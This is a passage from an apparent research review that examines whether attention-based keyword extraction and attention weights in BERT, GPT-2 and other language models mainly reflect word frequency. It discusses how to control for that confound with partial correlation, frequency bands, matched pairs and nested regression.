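These extractors rely on position more explicitly when they process full papers. Attention-Seeker processes the abstract first, then splits the rest of the paper into equal segments. It gives more weight to segments whose attention falls on phrases that scored highly in the abstract. On SemEval-2010, weighting the segments this way raised F1 for the top ten phrases from 21.0 to 22.8, while weighting the attention heads alone raised it only to 21.3. SAMRank scored 20.3 on the abstracts alone and 21.0 on the whole papers, which are thousands of words longer. Without a position baseline, we cannot tell how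 much of these scores comes from attention and how much from position.

### Why summed attention contains term frequency

A more basic problem is that AttentionRank adds up the attention a phrase receives over all its mentions, so a phrase with more mentions has more terms in its sum. Suppose a head is uninformative and spreads its weights evenly. In a sentence of $n$ words, each word receives $1/n$ from each of the $n$ words, for a total of 1. A word's total over the document is then its number of occurrences, or raw term frequency, even though the head has not distinguished between any two words.

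Real heads are not uniform, but the count can still dominate. The numbers in this example are invented, and TF-IDF uses the raw count:

| Word | Mentions | Attention per mention | Summed attention | IDF | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| volcano | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| magma | 5 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 20 |
| crater | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Krakatoa | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 5 |

Summed attention ranks the four words in the same order as TF-IDF, but attention per mention ranks them in the opposite order, so the agreement comes entirely from the number of mentions.

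Logarithms show how strong this effect can be. If a word occurs $f$ times and receives an average attention of $\bar a$ per mention, the two scores are

$$\log(\text{summed attention})=\log f+\log\bar a,\qquad \log(\text{TF-IDF})=\log f+\log(\text{IDF})$$

Suppose $\log f$ has a variance of 1 across the words of a document, the other two terms each have a variance of 0.25, and all three are uncorrelated. The correlation between the two scores is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, even though attention per mention is unrelated to IDF.

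Ding and Luo say that their attention sum implicitly accounts for repetition, and their results fit this. On full papers, AttentionRank did best with the attention sum alone, whereas the similarity score helped more on the short Inspec abstracts, where words seldom recur. AttentionRank also uses a crude counterpart of IDF, a document-frequency limit that removes any candidate found in more than 5 of the 500 Inspec abstracts. If attention were uniform, the sum and the limit together would amount to term frequency with a cut-off for common phrases.

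SAMRank and Attention-Seeker remove part of the effect by dividing each single word's score by how often the word occurs. In the example, this restores the order by attention per mention. But they do not divide the scores of longer phrases, which make up 74 to 87% of the labelled keyphrases in the four datasets. In full papers, they also add each candidate's scores across segments, so even a single word scores higher if it appears in more segments.

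Repetition is still a useful cue, since a paper that mentions magma fifty times is probably about magma. But in such cases we can identify the topic by counting words just as well as by using a language model.

### LECTOR's correction for frequency

The developers of Attention-Seeker met this problem when they worked with lecture slides. With two colleagues, López Zapata, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LECTOR*, applied AttentionRank to the Japanese slides of a programming course. It gave high scores to words such as "define" and "else", which recur in code examples but are not topics of the course. Their system LECTOR therefore multiplies the summed attention $a$ of a topic on a slide by a factor borrowed from smooth inverse frequency:

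$$\text{importance}=a\times\frac{k}{k+f}$$

They set $k$ between 0.0001 and 0.001 and describe $f$ as the frequency of the topic's words, which could mean two things. If $f$ is the number of times the topic occurs in the slides, it is always far larger than $k$, so the factor is approximately $k/f$. Adding up the importance over all slides then gives the average attention per mention times a constant, which removes the effect of repetition almost completely. But if $f$ is a word's share of a general corpus, the factor with $k$ at 0.0005 is 0.05 for a word that makes up 1% of the corpus and 0.98 for one that makes up 0.001%. This favors rare words but leaves the effect of repetition in place.

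Another of LECTOR's formulas uses the same symbol for the number of times a topic occurs across the slides, which supports the first reading. The small values of $k$ fit the second better, since smooth inverse frequency normally uses each word's share of a corpus. LECTOR also gives some weight back to frequency by multiplying the other part of its score, the similarity between topic and slide, by $f$ to a power of up to 0.25. This makes a topic with 16 mentions count up to twice as much as a topic with one.

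López Zapata and colleagues tested LECTOR on 2,255 slides from five years of the course, with nine keyphrases from the syllabus as labels. Averaged over all list lengths from 1 to 100, F1 was 20.1 for LECTOR, 15.9 for TF-IDF and 15.1 for AttentionRank. AttentionRank, which uses uncorrected attention, therefore did slightly worse than TF-IDF. LECTOR did better than both, but its lead was small in absolute terms. Among the top 15 topics, it found four of the nine keyphrases, and the other two methods each found three.

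In another part of the LECTOR study, 28 students chose up to five keyphrases per slide from a list combining LECTOR's top five with TF-IDF's. Measured against the students' most frequent choices, LECTOR scored 61.8 and TF-IDF 37.7. If the two methods' lists for a slide have no phrase in common, random choices would give each about 50, so the students clearly preferred LECTOR's suggestions. But besides attention, LECTOR also uses slide titles and a BERT trained further on the course material, so the result doesn't show how much the frequency correction contributed.

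## Do attention weights themselves follow word frequency?

Whether attention weights follow word frequency depends on the head, the model's training and the quantity measured. Some heads give most of their weight to rare words and others to common ones, so averaging the heads can cancel out the two patterns. In BERT, word frequency is much more closely related to the length of the vectors that the weights multiply than to the weights themselves. The largest weights often go to the first token, a separator or a punctuation mark, whatever the text is about.

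### Heads that favour rare words

The clearest early example is *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), in which Voita, Talbot and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French. The part of each network that processes the English sentence has 48 attention heads, eight in each of six layers. The researchers estimated how much each head contributed to the model's predictions by tracing those predictions back through the network. In every model, one head in the first layer contributed far more than the others in that layer, and it tended to attend to the rarest tokens in the sentence.

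The film subtitle results cover only sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common ones. The head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. Subtitle sentences average eight tokens, so a random choice would find the rarest about one time in eight. In a second dataset, which averages 24 tokens per sentence, the head pointed to one of the two rarest in over half of the sentences that met the same condition, compared with roughly 8% for a random choice. But the head's largest weight was usually low, which means it spread its attention over several tokens, so its weights are only a rough guide to rarity.

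Later the same year, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, concluded that this head was probably a result of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned quirks of its training data. They trained the same architecture on the same text for three tasks: translating, predicting the next word, and filling in masked words as BERT does. They measured a token's influence in a layer by preventing the other tokens from attending to it there and recording how much those tokens' vectors changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation model and in all layers of the next-word model, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word model.

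Masked-word training hides some input tokens and replaces others at random, which might teach a model not to depend too heavily on any one token. To test this, the researchers retrained the other two models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared.

Another possible explanation is that the random replacements made rare tokens unreliable in the altered training data. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 is usually rare. If all replacements are equally likely, a token that makes up one millionth of ordinary text would occur about 0.9 times as a genuine word and about 3.1 times as a random replacement in a million tokens of the altered data. More than three quarters of its occurrences would be noise. A model trained on such data should rely less on rare tokens, even if they are informative in normal text. The experiment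 is therefore good evidence that the influence of rare tokens depends on training, but weaker evidence that relying on them is a mistake.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar head in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open decoder, in a study of how the model reproduces passages from its training data. From 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens, the researchers selected 442 whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half. Using gradients, they identified one head in a low layer as especially active for these paragraphs. As the model begins its continuation, this head gives large weights to distinctive words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Most other heads in the layer give more weight to punctuation and stop words.

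The distinctive words also affect the recitation. In one paragraph, replacing "email" with a random token made the model recite 45 fewer of the 50 tokens correctly. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words to identify it and recall the rest. Search engines use IDF for a similar reason, since rare words help identify a document.

The head's attention correlates at −0.97 with how common a token is in the corpus. The researchers ranked the tokens within each paragraph by frequency and summed the attention at each rank over many paragraphs. This removes most of the variation between individual tokens, so the correlation within one paragraph is probably weaker. For example, if attention and frequency rank correlated at only −0.3 within single paragraphs, pooling 400 paragraphs could strengthen the correlation to about −0.99. The head clearly gives rare tokens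 more attention on average, but its weights on a given paragraph may differ a good deal from a ranking by rarity.

### How a head could detect rarity

A head can favour rare words only if the vectors it receives contain information about rarity. In *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, Choi, Jung and colleagues looked for this information by training a linear probe to predict each token's IDF in a collection of 3.2 million documents. The probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a token's vector by a learned coefficient and adds up the results.

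They first applied the probe to BERT's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before any attention takes place. Its predictions correlated with the true IDF at 0.97. With random vectors the correlation was only 0.04, so the probe cannot have succeeded just by memorising the answer for each token. The correlation was 0.78 for vectors from Word2Vec, an older method that learns from neighbouring words, and 0.95 for GloVe, which learns from word statistics for a whole corpus.

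BERT's training does not involve IDF, so its embeddings must pick up this information as a by-product of predicting words. The correlation falls steadily from 0.96 in the first layer to 0.80 in the twelfth, perhaps because each vector increasingly reflects the surrounding words. A successful probe shows that this information is available, but not that the model uses it.

An analysis of GPT-2 suggests how a head could use it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the score that a head computes before the softmax into two parts. Leaving out terms that cannot affect the weights, the score is

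$$s_{ij}=x_iWx_j^{\top}+b\,x_j^{\top}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the token the head updates, $x_j$ is the vector of a token it attends to, and the head's learned parameters determine $W$ and $b$. The first term compares the two tokens. The second, which Kamoda and colleagues call the self-assertion term, depends only on $x_j$. In the first layer, $x_j$ is a rescaled sum of the token's embedding and a vector for its position, so this term gives each vocabulary item a bonus or penalty that is largely the same in every sentence.

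Like the linear probe, the self-assertion term multiplies each number in a vector by a coefficient and adds up the results. If a head's coefficients resembled those of the IDF probe, the head would give more weight to rare tokens in any context. If the comparison part were equal for both words, an advantage of 2 in the scaled score would give "volcano" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of "the". This mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated, because the two findings come from different models. It would explain how a first-layer head can rank words much as a count table does, before the model has processed any context.

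### Opposite preferences in BERT's last layer

Choi and colleagues also compared IDF directly with attention. For each search query in their test set, they correlated the words' IDFs with the weights that the words receive when a head in BERT's last layer updates the CLS token. They then averaged the correlations over all queries, for BERT as released and for two versions trained further to rank search results. The table gives four of the twelve heads, along with averages calculated from all twelve:

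| Head | Before search training | After fine-tuning | After prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.32 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 9 | −0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.52 |
| Average of all heads | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Average of all heads, ignoring the sign | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Before search training, ten of the twelve heads had a negative correlation, and the highest correlation was only 0.08. These heads mostly gave more weight to common words, whereas TF-IDF gives more weight to rare ones. Search training increased the differences between several heads, and head 9 went from moderately favouring common words to fairly strongly favouring rare ones.

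A strongly negative correlation shows frequency dependence just as a strongly positive one does. In the query "who wrote the history of Timbuktu", a head whose weights have a correlation of −0.59 with IDF will tend to give "the" and "of" more weight than "Timbuktu". Multiplying its weights by −1 would turn them into a reasonable rarity score. The squared correlation gives the share of the variation in attention that IDF accounts for, which is about 35% for this head and 28% for the head at 0.53. A researcher who checked only for a preference for rare words would miss the confound in the first head, even though word frequency predicts its weights better than the second head's.

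The last two rows of the table show how averaging can hide this. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the typical strength of the relation, from 0.23 to 0.44, but the ordinary average hardly changed because positive and negative values from different heads partly cancel out. An attention score averaged over heads may therefore look nearly independent of frequency even if most heads are not.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the negative heads perform functions that TF-IDF scoring cannot. They may be right, since a head that attends to common words could be gathering grammatical information. They also tried several ways of adding true IDF values to the training, but none improved the search results. They suggest that BERT may already have enough information about IDF.

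### The vectors that the weights multiply

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether attention weights, or the lengths of the transformed value vectors they multiply, follow word frequency. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, averaged each token's weights and vector lengths over all heads, and compared both with the token's frequency rank in a reconstruction of BERT's training data. Rank 1 is the most common token, so a positive correlation means higher values for rarer tokens.

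| Tokens included | Attention weight and frequency rank | Vector length and frequency rank |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Without special tokens, full stops and commas | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Vector length follows rarity closely in both rows. BERT apparently limits the contribution of common words mainly by giving them short vectors.

An invented example shows how this works. A head is updating "volcano" and draws on a start token, on "the" and on "volcano" itself:

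| Token | Attention weight | Vector length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| volcano | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

"The" and "volcano" have the same weight, but "volcano" adds four times as much to the output. The start token has three times the weight of "volcano" but adds less than half as much as "volcano" does. This example exaggerates the differences in vector length. Within a typical BERT head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths is about 22% of their average.

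The correlation of 0.06 for attention weights is misleading on its own. Full stops and commas are the second and third most common tokens in BERT's vocabulary, and they receive very large weights, as do the CLS and SEP tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues leave these tokens out, the correlation rises to 0.28, which shows a mild preference for rare words among the rest. This figure is still an average over heads, so individual heads could have much stronger preferences, some for rare words and others for common ones, as in the search experiment.

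Multiplying each attention weight by the vector's length describes a word's contribution better than the weight alone does, but length closely tracks rarity. Among ordinary tokens, weight and length are almost uncorrelated (−0.06). If the weights varied five times as much as the lengths on a logarithmic scale, the correlations with rarity of 0.28 for weight and 0.69 for length would give their product a correlation of about 0.41. A readout that is more faithful to the model can therefore depend more on word frequency, which makes a frequency baseline more necessary.

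### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention almost regardless of its meaning. In BERT, the main sinks are SEP and punctuation. In decoders, the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text.

The usual explanation is that the weights must add up to 1, so when nothing in a sentence is relevant to a head, its weight must still go somewhere. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first token as a stable place for this surplus weight, and reports that the pattern is concentrated in specialised heads. A sink can take the surplus with little effect on the head's output if its vector is short. In BERT, the weight on SEP and the length of its vector correlate at −0.69, so the vector tends to be shorter where the weight is larger.

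*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head's output is approximately

$$(1-A_0)\sum_{j\geq 1}\tilde A_j v_j$$

where $A_0$ is the weight on the first token, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and $\tilde A_j$ is that token's share of the remaining weight. The sink works like a volume control. With 0.95 of the weight on the first token, the head contributes at 5% of full strength, however it divides the rest. A readout that rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 would turn the volume back up, and would count a nearly inactive head as much as an active one.

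Sinks have little to do with rarity. Separators and full stops are very common, but the first token can be any word, and in GPT-2 it draws attention because of its position. Kamoda and colleagues trace this to the step that rescales each vector before the first attention layer. This attention to the first token also explains why GPT-2 did so badly on the emphasis task, where its best head always ranked the first word highest. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a text repeats "the" many times, the repetitions receive about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of a normal sentence. The word's frequency in the language has not changed, so the unusual context must be responsible.

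A much simpler model shows a similar split between weight and content. *Attention Word Embedding* (Sonkar, Waters and Baraniuk, 2020) adds attention to Word2Vec, so that the model predicts a hidden word from a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. The weights do not have to add up to 1. In "professor scolded students for playing games", with "playing" hidden, "for" has a weight of 2,190 and "games" only 2.3. Sonkar and colleagues note that the vector of "for" is barely similar to that of "playing" (0.001, against 0.975 for "games"), and conclude that such words do not affect the prediction. But the model multiplies weight by similarity, so the large weight of "for" offsets its low similarity, and the product is about 2.2 for both words. The 0.001 is rounded, so the true product for "for" could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.3.

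In transformers too, sinks do more than absorb surplus attention weight, which is how they are usually explained. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of later tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the later tokens' vectors have a similarity of about 0.2 to one another. The model's predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse as they shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero, which should have made little difference if the sink only absorbed surplus weight. They conclude that the sink cancels out the combined effect of many small, uninformative weights.

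Their measure of a token's contribution therefore includes direction as well as weight and length. In the "volcano" example, suppose that the vectors of "the" and "volcano" point the same way and the start token's vector points the opposite way. The output then has a length of 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.35. "Volcano" accounts for 114% of it, "the" for 29%, and the start token, which has the largest attention weight, for −43%.

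### How much of this holds in current decoders?

Attention sinks are still common in decoders, but they are not inevitable. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, who added a gate that lets each head reduce its own output. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all the heads shared one gate value, it fell only to 30.1%. This supports the view that sinks arise because heads have no other way to switch off. The largest model had 15 billion parameters, and the texts went up to 128,000 tokens, so the result may not carry over to larger models and longer texts. A small design choice like this gate can make two decoders give the first word very different importance scores.

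The evidence for rare-token heads in decoders comes from smaller and older models, and it is mixed. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) tested whether neurons that specialise in rare tokens depend on particular attention heads in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. Switching off one head, whether influential or randomly chosen, had only a small effect on these neurons, but switching off all the heads in a layer reduced their activity by 45 to 50%. This is compatible with the GPT-Neo result, since a head can favour rare tokens without being the only route for information about them. But it suggests that a search for one "rarity head" could miss much of how a model processes rare words.

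Frequency can also affect how well a head works. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The same rule applies to all tokens, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises an experiment by Niu and colleagues in which the copying worked less well for rare tokens. A rare word could therefore receive an unusual attention score because the head handles it poorly, rather than because the head responds to rarity itself.

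Attention weights alone remain a poor guide to contribution in decoders. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how much of the variation in tokens' contributions each factor explains:

| Factors | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Weight and vector length | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Weight and vector direction | 0.31 | 0.83 |

Without the first token, a vector's direction adds far more than its length. So even if rare words have longer vectors in Llama, as they do in BERT, length would probably be a smaller part of the explanation for which words contribute most.

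The broadest evidence on recent decoders comes from Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They compared 67 open models, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. For each token, they multiplied the attention weights by the length of the vector the head adds to the output, then combined the results over all heads and later positions. After removing the average effect of position, they correlated each model's scores with the consensus of the other models. The average correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. Deleting punctuation and spaces raised the correlation slightly, so punctuation sinks cannot explain the agreement.

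The heads that provide the attention differed from model to model. Within a model, attention was divided among layers in nearly the same way for one half of the documents as for the other (0.99), but the division was much less similar between models of different architectures (0.37). Finding a useful head in one model is therefore not a good reason to expect its counterpart at the same depth in another.

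However, agreement between models is not evidence that attention captures meaning. Maiorca and colleagues also measured how strongly each input token affects the predictions of Mamba and RWKV, language models with no attention mechanism. These measurements matched the attention consensus about as well as a transformer's did. The scores must therefore reflect properties of the text that quite different networks respond to. Word frequency is one such property, and a word's count is the same whichever of the 67 models it is compared with.

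## How can a signal of importance be separated from a preference for rare words?

A researcher can remove the effect of word frequency from both measures before comparing them, or compare only words that are equally rare. For BERT's gradient saliency, removing the effect of frequency lowers the agreement with human gaze, but most of it remains. Much less remains after removing the effect of word length. The strictest tests compare occurrences of the same word, which word counts cannot distinguish.

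### How rarity makes two measures agree

Rarity is a confound because it affects both the model's attention and the human data it is compared with. Some heads give rare words larger weights, and readouts that add up the weights of a word's pieces give higher scores to the rare words that tokenisers split. People also take longer to recognise rare words, and annotators mark them more often because the most common words are mostly grammatical. Attention and human judgements can therefore agree even if the model responds only to rarity.

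A test could separate the two by changing a word's importance while keeping its rarity the same. Replacing "not" with "now" in "Thaddeus says the bridge is not safe" reverses the message, and "now" is less important to the new sentence than "not" was to the original. If the two words are equally common, an attention head that responds only to rarity will give them the same weight.

*From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) compared the age at which Spanish-speaking children learn 225 nouns with the surprisal of those nouns in three language models, and found that word frequency almost entirely explained the agreement between the two. In all six comparisons, children learned the less predictable nouns later, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.31. But those nouns were also rarer in speech to children, and frequency in that speech correlated with age of learning at −0.59. In a regression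 that already included frequency and word length, surprisal explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in age. For adult readers, however, surprisal from one of the models still correlated with reading time at 0.20 after the same two controls.

Word length is a second confound, since rare words tend to be long and readers look at long words for longer. Adding up the attention weights of a word's pieces also favours long words, even in an untrained network. Zou and colleagues tested networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing about frequency or meaning. A regression on their attention weights still predicted reading times with a score of about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pretrained networks.

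### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how much two measures would still agree if a third did not vary. Let $x$ be the model's score, $y$ the human measure and $z$ the word's rarity:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{xz}r_{yz}$ is the correlation that rarity alone would produce. If attention and labels each correlate with rarity at 0.7 and with each other at 0.49, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0, so they show no agreement once rarity is accounted for. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variation left in both measures.

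The 2021 study of BERT on GECO and ZuCo reports the correlations that the formula needs for gradient saliency. On ZuCo, saliency correlates with gaze at 0.68 and with word frequency at −0.65, and gaze correlates with frequency at −0.52. The product of the last two is 0.338, so the numerator is 0.342. The denominator is 0.649, and the partial correlation is 0.53. The same calculation gives the other values:

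| Dataset | Saliency and gaze | Controlling for frequency | Controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZuCo (film reviews and Wikipedia) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| GECO (novel) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Frequency therefore explains only a modest part of saliency's agreement with gaze, while length explains more than half. Controlling for both would require the correlation between length and frequency, which the study does not report. If word length and rarity correlate at 0.6 to 0.8, controlling for both would leave a correlation between saliency and gaze of 0.28 to 0.35 on ZuCo and 0.14 to 0.19 on GECO. Controlling for frequency as well as length would thus make little difference.

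All these figures are approximate. The published values are rank correlations averaged over sentences, and a partial correlation calculated from averages may not equal the average of the partial correlations. Rounding in the published values could also move the lowest figure, 0.17, up or down by about 0.02. It would be better to compute the partial correlation within each sentence before averaging, but this requires the original data.

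The figures also concern saliency, not attention. The study does not report how BERT's attention correlates with frequency or length, so the same calculation cannot be done for attention. But the formula does set a limit for the attention flow scores of Brandl and colleagues. On film reviews, BERT's flow correlated with gaze at 0.62 and rarity at 0.66. Rarity could explain all of flow's agreement with gaze only if flow and rarity correlated at 0.62/0.66, or 0.94. On Wikipedia sentences, that correlation would have to be 0.56/0.41, which is impossible because it is more than 1. Some of the agreement between BERT's flow and gaze on Wikipedia must therefore come from something other than this measure of rarity, which could include word length.

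### Frequency bands and matched pairs

Partial correlation assumes that rarity has a straight-line relation with both measures, or with their ranks. Frequency bands avoid this assumption. The researcher sorts words into groups of similar frequency and measures the agreement within each group. In this invented example, attention and human importance both run from 1 to 6:

| Word | Frequency band | Attention | Human importance |
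|---|---|---|---|
| the | common | 1 | 1 |
| not | common | 1 | 2 |
| of | common | 2 | 1 |
| no | common | 2 | 2 |
| Thaddeus | rare | 5 | 5 |
| eruption | rare | 5 | 6 |
| approximately | rare | 6 | 5 |
| evacuate | rare | 6 | 6 |

Attention correlates with human judgments of importance at 0.94 over all eight words, but the correlation is zero within each frequency band. The attention score only separates rare words from common ones, so it cannot distinguish "evacuate" from "approximately".

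The bands need to be narrow because word frequency still varies within each one. If the logarithms of the words' frequencies are evenly spread, dividing them into $k$ equal bands leaves $1/k^2$ of their variance inside the bands, which is a quarter with two bands and 1% with ten. However, narrower bands contain fewer words, so each correlation is less certain. If frequency still predicts the human labels within a band, the band is too wide.

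Sorting words into bands controls only for the property that defines the bands. *The Depth of a Prediction* sorts words into ten bands of equal surprisal, then compares words that a model resolves in late layers with words it resolves in early ones. The late words were still shorter in 74 of 80 combinations of model and reading corpus, and more frequent in 65. Words in a band of equal frequency could likewise differ greatly in length.

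Matched pairs make it easier to hold several properties constant. The researcher pairs an important word with an unimportant one of the same word class and nearly equal frequency and length, then counts how often the important word gets the higher attention score. A score that depends only on frequency will be higher for the important word in about half the pairs. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a success rate of 55% is two standard errors above chance.

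Church and Gale's "boycott" and "somewhat" show why the choice of frequency measure matters. The two words occur almost equally often, but "boycott" appears in fewer documents, so it has the higher IDF. If attention were also higher for "boycott", this pair would show that attention captures more than the number of occurrences, but not that it captures more than IDF. Testing attention against IDF requires words that also appear in the same number of documents.

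Both methods also discard words. Most texts contain no rare, unimportant word that matches a rare, important one in length and part of speech, so the pairs a researcher can find may not represent the whole text.

### Asking what attention adds

Research on reading times has the most developed method for controlling several properties without discarding words. The researcher fits two regressions, one nested in the other. The full one might be

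$$\text{time}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{frequency}+\beta_2\,\text{length}+\beta_3\,\text{surprisal}+\beta_4\,\text{attention}+\text{error}$$

and the baseline is the same equation without the attention term. If attention only reflects the other three properties, adding it will not improve predictions for new text.

Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, measure the improvement on text that the regressions have not seen. For $n$ observed reading times $t_i$, it is

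$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(t_i)}{p_{\text{base}}(t_i)}$$

where $p$ is the probability density that each regression gives to the observed time. Suppose a reader spends 300 milliseconds on "not". The baseline predicts 250 and the full regression 280, both with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 50. The logarithm of the ratio is then (50² − 20²)/(2 × 50²), or 0.42. A word for which the full regression predicts worse than the baseline contributes a negative number.

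$\Delta$ must be measured on new text because an extra term nearly always improves the fit to the data used to fit the regression, even if the term is random noise. Kiegeland and colleagues add that the size of $\Delta$ depends on the unit of analysis. A regression on tokens has different observations from a regression on words, so their values of $\Delta$ are not directly comparable.

*The Depth of a Prediction* is a good example of such a test, although it examines layers instead of attention weights. It uses ten language models and 81,957 words from eight English reading corpora. Its controls include the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, the current word's position in the sentence, its surprisal, and the model's uncertainty about the next word. With these controls, the layer-based measure improved predictions of reading times by 0.00026 natural-log units per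 word. Over 10,000 words, that makes the observed reading times about 13 times as probable. The gain is only 2.1% of the gain from adding surprisal to the basic word properties.

Two other checks in the same study could also be applied to attention. Shuffling the order of the layers, which preserves the number of terms in the regression, removed the improvement, and so did using untrained networks. For attention, a researcher could shuffle the scores among words of equal frequency. The shuffled scores would still favour rare words, so any advantage of the real scores would have to come from something other than a preference for rare words. The study's result also depended heavily on the choice of texts. GPT-2's improvement came almost entirely from one corpus, and that of the Pythia models from another. Treating the eight corpora as a sample of all possible ones gives an estimated average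 improvement of only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

Mielczarek and Kallmeyer, in *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*, applied nested regression to attention. They trained a model similar to GPT-2 and measured how each word distributes its attention over the preceding words, for example how evenly and how far back. With frequency, length and surprisal in the baseline, a one-standard-deviation increase in any of four such measures was associated with about 3 milliseconds more reading time, compared with 8 for surprisal. But none of the four made a significant difference once the baseline also included the word's position in the sentence.

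Position is a plausible confound because later words have more words to attend to. Entropy, which measures how evenly a word spreads its attention, is 1 bit for equal weights on two words and 4 bits for equal weights on 16, so a word can score higher just because it comes later. Such measures describe the attention a word gives, not the attention it receives, so they are not importance scores. In a decoder, the attention a word receives also depends on its position, and controlling for frequency, length and surprisal does not account for that.

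### How a poor frequency estimate weakens the control

All the methods so far rely on an estimate of how rare each word is, and an imprecise estimate leaves part of the confound in place. Suppose again that attention and gaze each correlate at 0.7 with true rarity and have no other connection. If the researcher's word counts correlate at only 0.8 with true rarity, they will correlate at 0.56 with attention and with gaze. The partial correlation is then (0.49 − 0.56²)/(1 − 0.56²), or 0.26. This remainder comes entirely from errors in the counts, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the attention score contains information beyond frequency.

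Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, examine errors in estimating unigram surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability regardless of context. They propose that an estimate should approximate the word's true frequency, reflect what human readers expect, and come from the same language model as the surprisal in context. These aims can conflict. For example, counts from film subtitles often predict human responses better than counts from edited texts.

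Their main example is "The soup was seasoned with", followed by either "salt" or "coriander". Subtracting a word's surprisal in context from its unigram surprisal shows how much the context helps to predict it:

| Source of unigram surprisal | Help from context for "salt" | Help from context for "coriander" |
|---|---|---|
| Published word-frequency list | 14.62 − 2.96 = 11.66 | 20.10 − 8.58 = 11.52 |
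| The language model itself | 19.63 − 2.96 = 16.67 | 31.52 − 8.58 = 22.94 |

With frequencies from the published list, the context seems to help equally with both words. With the model's own frequencies, it helps much more with "coriander". Hopton and colleagues then used this measure of help from context to predict gaze in eleven languages. It predicted gaze better with the model's frequencies, so the choice of frequencies can change how much a predictor seems to contribute. Unigram surprisal remained a stronger predictor than surprisal in context.

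The model's own frequencies can, however, be less accurate than published ones. The model in the example is multilingual, and Hopton and colleagues found that the text it generates leans towards Hebrew, Greek and Russian, so it gives the word "The" a unigram surprisal of 16.04, compared with 4.22 in the published list. In bits, these values correspond to about one word in 67,000 and one in 19, and the second is clearly closer to English usage. A variant of their method that draws separate samples for each language gave similar results for gaze.

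They also prove that estimates of unigram surprisal are too high on average, even if the estimated probabilities are correct on average. Suppose a word's true frequency is 10 per million, and a small corpus gives an estimate of either 5 or 15 with equal chance, so the average is correct. Halving the frequency adds 1 bit of surprisal, but raising it by half subtracts only 0.58, so the estimated surprisal is 0.21 bits too high on average. The bias is worst for rare words, whose counts vary most relative to their size and for which a frequency control matters most.

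Differences between sources of word counts add to the problem. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that how well counts correlate with reading times varies considerably between corpora, even after allowing for corpus size. Kiegeland and colleagues note that a popular word-frequency package strips punctuation, so "and" with a full stop and a comma attached gets the same probability as "and" alone.

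A simple precaution is to run the analysis with word frequencies from more than one source. Portillo López used two Spanish frequency lists, whose values correlated at 0.95. The effect of surprisal on adult reading time was 0.087 standard deviations with either list, while the effect of frequency changed from −0.066 to −0.090. For attention, one source should ideally reflect the model's training data, which would better explain a head's preference for rare words, and another should reflect the language that readers encounter, which would better explain gaze.

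### The same word in different contexts

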